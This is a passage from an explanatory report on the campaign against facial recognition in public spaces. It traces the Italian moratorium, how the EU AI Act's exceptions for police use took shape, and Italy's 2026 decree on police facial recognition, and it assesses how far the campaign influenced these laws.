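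It was also hard to interest people in the subject. Ella Jakubowska, who coordinated the campaign, spoke of having to translate "a quite heavy policy message" into something that affects people's daily lives. Five of the 14 successful initiatives concern the treatment of animals, which needs much less explanation. But an initiative on a technical subject can succeed if the subject already has a large online following. Stop Destroying Videogames gathered 1,294,188 verified signatures (European Commission, 2026).

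Finally, the campaigners had another way to seek a ban. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and EDRi soon told supporters that their signatures would help it persuade undecided members of the European Parliament. Naranjo later said that the initiative was "the tool" and the campaign was the goal, but that could be hindsight, since in 2021 EDRi still hoped to run the seventh successful initiative. The funding record is firmer evidence of a shift, because the last declared contribution dates from 1 August 2021, a year before collection closed. Still, the organisers had not given up on signatures, since the volunteer training and the Italian stands came after that contribution.

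The shortfall in signatures seems to have pushed the campaign towards lobbying, rather than lobbying causing the shortfall. By early June 2021 the campaign needed over 2,200 signatures a day to reach a million, even with the full extension, and its best months had brought in about 510 a day. Persuading the AI Act's negotiators had become the more realistic way to get a ban.

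## What changed in Italian and European law

Lawmakers in Rome and Brussels were working on facial recognition while the initiative was still collecting signatures. Italy acted first, temporarily suspending facial recognition by cameras in public places. In 2024 the EU adopted permanent rules that let each country decide how much to allow its police to use the technology, and Italy used that freedom in 2026.

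### The Italian moratorium

The Italian Parliament passed the moratorium on 1 December 2021, when it converted decree-law 139 of that October into ordinary law. A decree-law is an emergency measure that lapses unless Parliament converts it within 60 days, and Parliament often adds provisions when it does so. The addition to Article 9 suspended the installation and use of video surveillance with facial recognition in places that are public or open to the public. It applied to both public authorities and private parties, and anyone who violated it risked a fine under data protection law. The suspension was to last until a law on the subject came into force, or until 31 December 2023 at the latest.

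The Garante, which the campaign wrongly credited with the moratorium, has only a narrow role in it. Police may still use facial recognition if the Garante has given a favourable opinion, and courts and prosecutors carrying out judicial functions do not need one. The moratorium is therefore strictest for businesses, such as cinemas and supermarkets, and weaker for the police, whose cameras were the campaign's main concern. It also covers only video surveillance systems, so officers could keep searching their database with SARI Enterprise. It did not stop the cameras at Rome's Olympic Stadium, which operated until 2025.

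In 2023 Parliament moved the moratorium's deadline to the end of 2025. According to a statement of 12 March 2026 by the Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali, the network to which the Hermes Center belongs, Parliament added the next extension by amendment while converting the government's yearly decree on expiring deadlines into law. That law, Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Legge 27 febbraio 2026, n. 26* (2026), took effect on 1 March, so the moratorium appears to have lapsed for two months before Parliament revived it until 31 December 2027.

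### How the EU ban acquired its exceptions

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, two months after the citizens' initiative opened. The draft would have banned the police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with exceptions for serious crimes, threats and missing children. It classed retrospective identification as "high-risk", which meant it would be lawful if the system met certain requirements.

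That June, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national authorities such as the Garante, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for much more. They called for a general ban on the automated recognition of faces, gait, voices and other human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". Their proposal was simpler and stricter than the citizens' initiative, whose wording left room to argue about which uses were "undue".

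On 6 October 2021 the European Parliament voted by 377 to 248, with 62 abstentions, for a resolution on police use of AI. It asked the Commission to ban any police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. The wording was close to the campaign's, but the resolution had no legal force. In June 2023 Parliament went further in its negotiating position on the AI Act, which would have banned real-time identification in public without exceptions and allowed retrospective identification only for serious crimes, with a court's permission. National governments wanted more leeway for their police, and they got it in the compromise of December 2023.

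### The AI Act compared with the demand

Under the final Act, police may use real-time identification in public for three purposes: to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific and imminent threat to life; and to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judicial or independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

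The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and police can rely on its exceptions only if their country's law allows it. The Rete per i Diritti Umani Digitali pointed out in March 2026 that Italy had not yet passed such a law, so even its police should not have been running real-time systems.

The rules on retrospective identification are looser. Police searching recordings for a suspect must seek authorisation within 48 hours, except when first identifying a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. They may not run untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a missing person. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Italian moratorium expires four weeks later.

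| What the initiative asked for | What the AI Act provides |
|---|---|
| An end to indiscriminate use in public spaces | A ban on real-time police use, with exceptions; retrospective use remains lawful under conditions |
| Rules for private bodies as well as public ones | The real-time ban covers law enforcement only; shops remain subject to general data protection law |
| Limits on development as well as use | Companies may still develop and sell real-time systems |
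| Coverage of all biometric data | Covers faces, gait, voices and other biometric data |
| A permanent prohibition | The ban has no expiry date |

The Act also bans building face databases through untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage. This is the campaign's clearest substantive success, because it makes Clearview's way of collecting photographs illegal throughout the EU. Migrants gain much less from the Act, because its preamble excludes border control from "publicly accessible spaces".

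Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "targeted". A legislator can call a live search for one abducted child targeted because the watch-list contains one face. The campaign considers the same search indiscriminate because the software has to make a template of every passer-by's face to find that child. Both descriptions are accurate, but the Act mostly adopts the legislator's and relies on time limits and prior approval to protect everyone else.

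### Italy's 2026 decree on police use

In September 2025 the Italian Parliament gave the government the task of writing detailed rules for the police. The Council of Ministers gave a decree its first approval on 10 June 2026 and sent the text, *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (Camera dei deputati, 2026), to Parliament for an opinion.

Article 8 of the draft allowed real-time identification to prevent serious threats and to find missing people and victims of certain crimes. A provincial police chief, or another senior officer, would ask the public prosecutor for permission, specifying the people sought, the area, the duration and the database. Permission could last up to 15 days, and the prosecutor could renew it for 15 more days at a time, with no overall limit. In an emergency, the police could begin after telling the prosecutor orally. They then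 had 24 hours to file a request, and the prosecutor had another 24 hours to decide. A separate article covered suspects and fugitives and required the prosecutor to get a judge's permission.

The police would have to notify the Garante after each use. But the judicial authorities could delay the notice for three months, and then for three more, so the Garante might not learn of a search until six months after it ended.

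Article 10 concerned retrospective identification and caused more trouble. It let the police add facial recognition to existing video surveillance and switch it on only after a crime, to identify people already under suspicion. Because the software needs a set of faces to compare the suspect with, the system would take biometric data from the face of everyone who entered places and events with "public order and security" needs. It would store these data for seven days, along with the names and any seat numbers on their tickets.

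Article 10 provides a legal basis for a practice very close to what the Interior Ministry had been doing at the Olympic Stadium until the Garante found that it had no adequate legal basis.

The government defended the draft by arguing that collecting the data and recognising people are separate steps, and that recognition happens only after a crime, as Il Post's *Come funzionerebbe il riconoscimento facciale che vuole il governo* (2026) explained. The draft also prohibited generalised identification. Separating the two steps has some value, since nobody learns who attended a rally unless an officer runs a comparison. But the Garante had rejected SARI Real Time even though the ministry promised immediate deletion, and keeping the data for a week is harder to defend.

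Critics pressed this point at hearings of the Chamber's EU policies committee in July. Paolucci's evidence, *Osservazioni sullo schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), focused on Article 10. In another submission, critics called seven days disproportionate for people with no connection to a crime and argued that the system broke the AI Act's ban on scraping camera footage to build face databases. The government could reply that using a camera at a gate is not scraping, and that the ban was not meant to prevent a database it empties every week. A court may eventually have to decide whether the ban applies.

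In late July a European Commission spokesperson said the AI Act imposed "a clear ban" on facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). This overstated the ban by leaving out its exceptions. The Italian government answered that it would continue to respect EU rules.

### What the government changed in August

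The Council of Ministers approved the decree on 4 August with several changes, mainly on the collection of biometric data in public places, as Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) reported. The most concrete change was to Article 10, which in the June draft had let officers run a retrospective search on their own responsibility. Cimmarusti, in *Real-time facial recognition*, described a new duty to ask the prosecutor for authorisation within 24 hours of switching the system on. If the prosecutor refuses, the police must stop and delete the results, unless these are evidence of a crime. A newsletter from the police union SIAP (2026) lists further additions, including minimum requirements for the databases, duties to delete data and a ban on accumulating biometric data.

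At least for real-time use, news reports overstated the change when they described a new double check by a prosecutor and a judge. The June draft already required a judge's approval in criminal investigations, and the August version of Article 8 still left preventive searches to the prosecutor alone. Relying on the prosecutor alone could become a legal weakness, because in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation is not independent enough to authorise access to them. The government could reasonably reply that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and do not answer to the government.

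The Garante had supported the draft in an opinion of 14 July, but with conditions, one of which concerned the duty to delete data that the police collect without permission. Article 8 exempted data lawfully obtained on "another legal basis", and the Garante wanted the law to define when that exemption applied. In *Facial recognition*, a 10 September article in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, Cimmarusti found that the government had only added a reference to the general decree on police data. That left it unclear when the police could keep data they had collected without permission. The dispute was reportedly one reason why the decree was still unpublished that day.

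The text was published on 15 September. It is now Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026 and has been in force since 30 September, according to NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Studio Cataldi's *IA*, a legal summary, confirms that the published version keeps the seven-day storage and the link between faces and tickets. The June draft gave the interior minister three months from entry into force to decide how the system would collect and store the faces. If the final text kept that deadline, it falls at the end of December.

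The decree's effect on the moratorium is less clear, because the moratorium ends early if a law regulating the subject comes into force. The decree is probably such a law for the national police forces, but the draft's police rules did not cover municipal police, cinemas or supermarkets. The moratorium therefore probably still binds businesses and town councils until the end of 2027, although a company that sells cameras might argue otherwise. SIAP reports that local authorities may now help install and maintain the equipment, so a city such as Como could perhaps pay for cameras that the State Police then use.

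The Hermes Center's network called for a total ban in July, while the committees were examining the draft. Carrer does not appear to have commented publicly on the final decree. However, the decree is relevant to her 2025 warning that retrospective searches could drift towards real-time use, since under Article 10 the system prepares everyone's biometric data before there is anything to investigate.

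### How far the campaign influenced the law

The network made its boldest claim in a March 2026 statement, calling its own efforts "fundamental" to the latest extension of the moratorium. Riccardo Magi of +Europa, a small liberal opposition party, proposed the amendment. He comes from Italy's Radical movement, as do two of the campaign's partners, Associazione Luca Coscioni and Certi Diritti, so the campaigners would have had little trouble reaching him. But the statement does not mention a meeting with him, or a letter or draft that they gave him. An opposition amendment also needs votes from the majority, and the government gave up little with this one because the police already had their exception.

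The original moratorium has a similar history. Filippo Sensi, a deputy from the centre-left Democratic Party, proposed a suspension in April 2021, the month the Garante rejected SARI Real Time. The Hermes Center had by then been campaigning publicly for five months and may well have helped put the subject on Parliament's agenda, though the Garante's decisions could have done so without it. Bargaining was also a motive, since a suspension of facial recognition could be offered to critics of other changes in the same article of the decree-law, which gave public bodies more freedom to process personal data and removed one of the Garante's powers.

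The European Commission had considered a ban before the campaign began. A draft paper that leaked in January 2020 included the option of prohibiting facial recognition in public places for three to five years, but the Commission dropped the idea a month later. The best evidence of the campaign's influence is the European Parliament's move from a non-binding resolution in 2021 to a nearly complete ban in its 2023 negotiating text. EDRi lobbied throughout that period, but so did others, and the two data protection bodies had more authority than any petition. The Hermes Center's own recorded contact, in May 2022, was with the Greens-European Free Alliance, which had published a study of biometric mass surveillance the previous October and was already sympathetic to the campaign.

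The changes to the 2026 decree have better-documented causes. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, attributes the compromise to the warning from Brussels, protests by the opposition, and a week of quarrelling between two governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia. The Garante's conditions should be added to that list. Campaigners may have given the opposition arguments, but the government kept the system that campaigners most objected to and added safeguards.

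The Garante's rejection of SARI Real Time, which the campaign had celebrated as a victory, probably had a clearer influence on the decree. The Garante had said that a law would have to define when the police may use live recognition and whom they may look for, and Article 8 does so.
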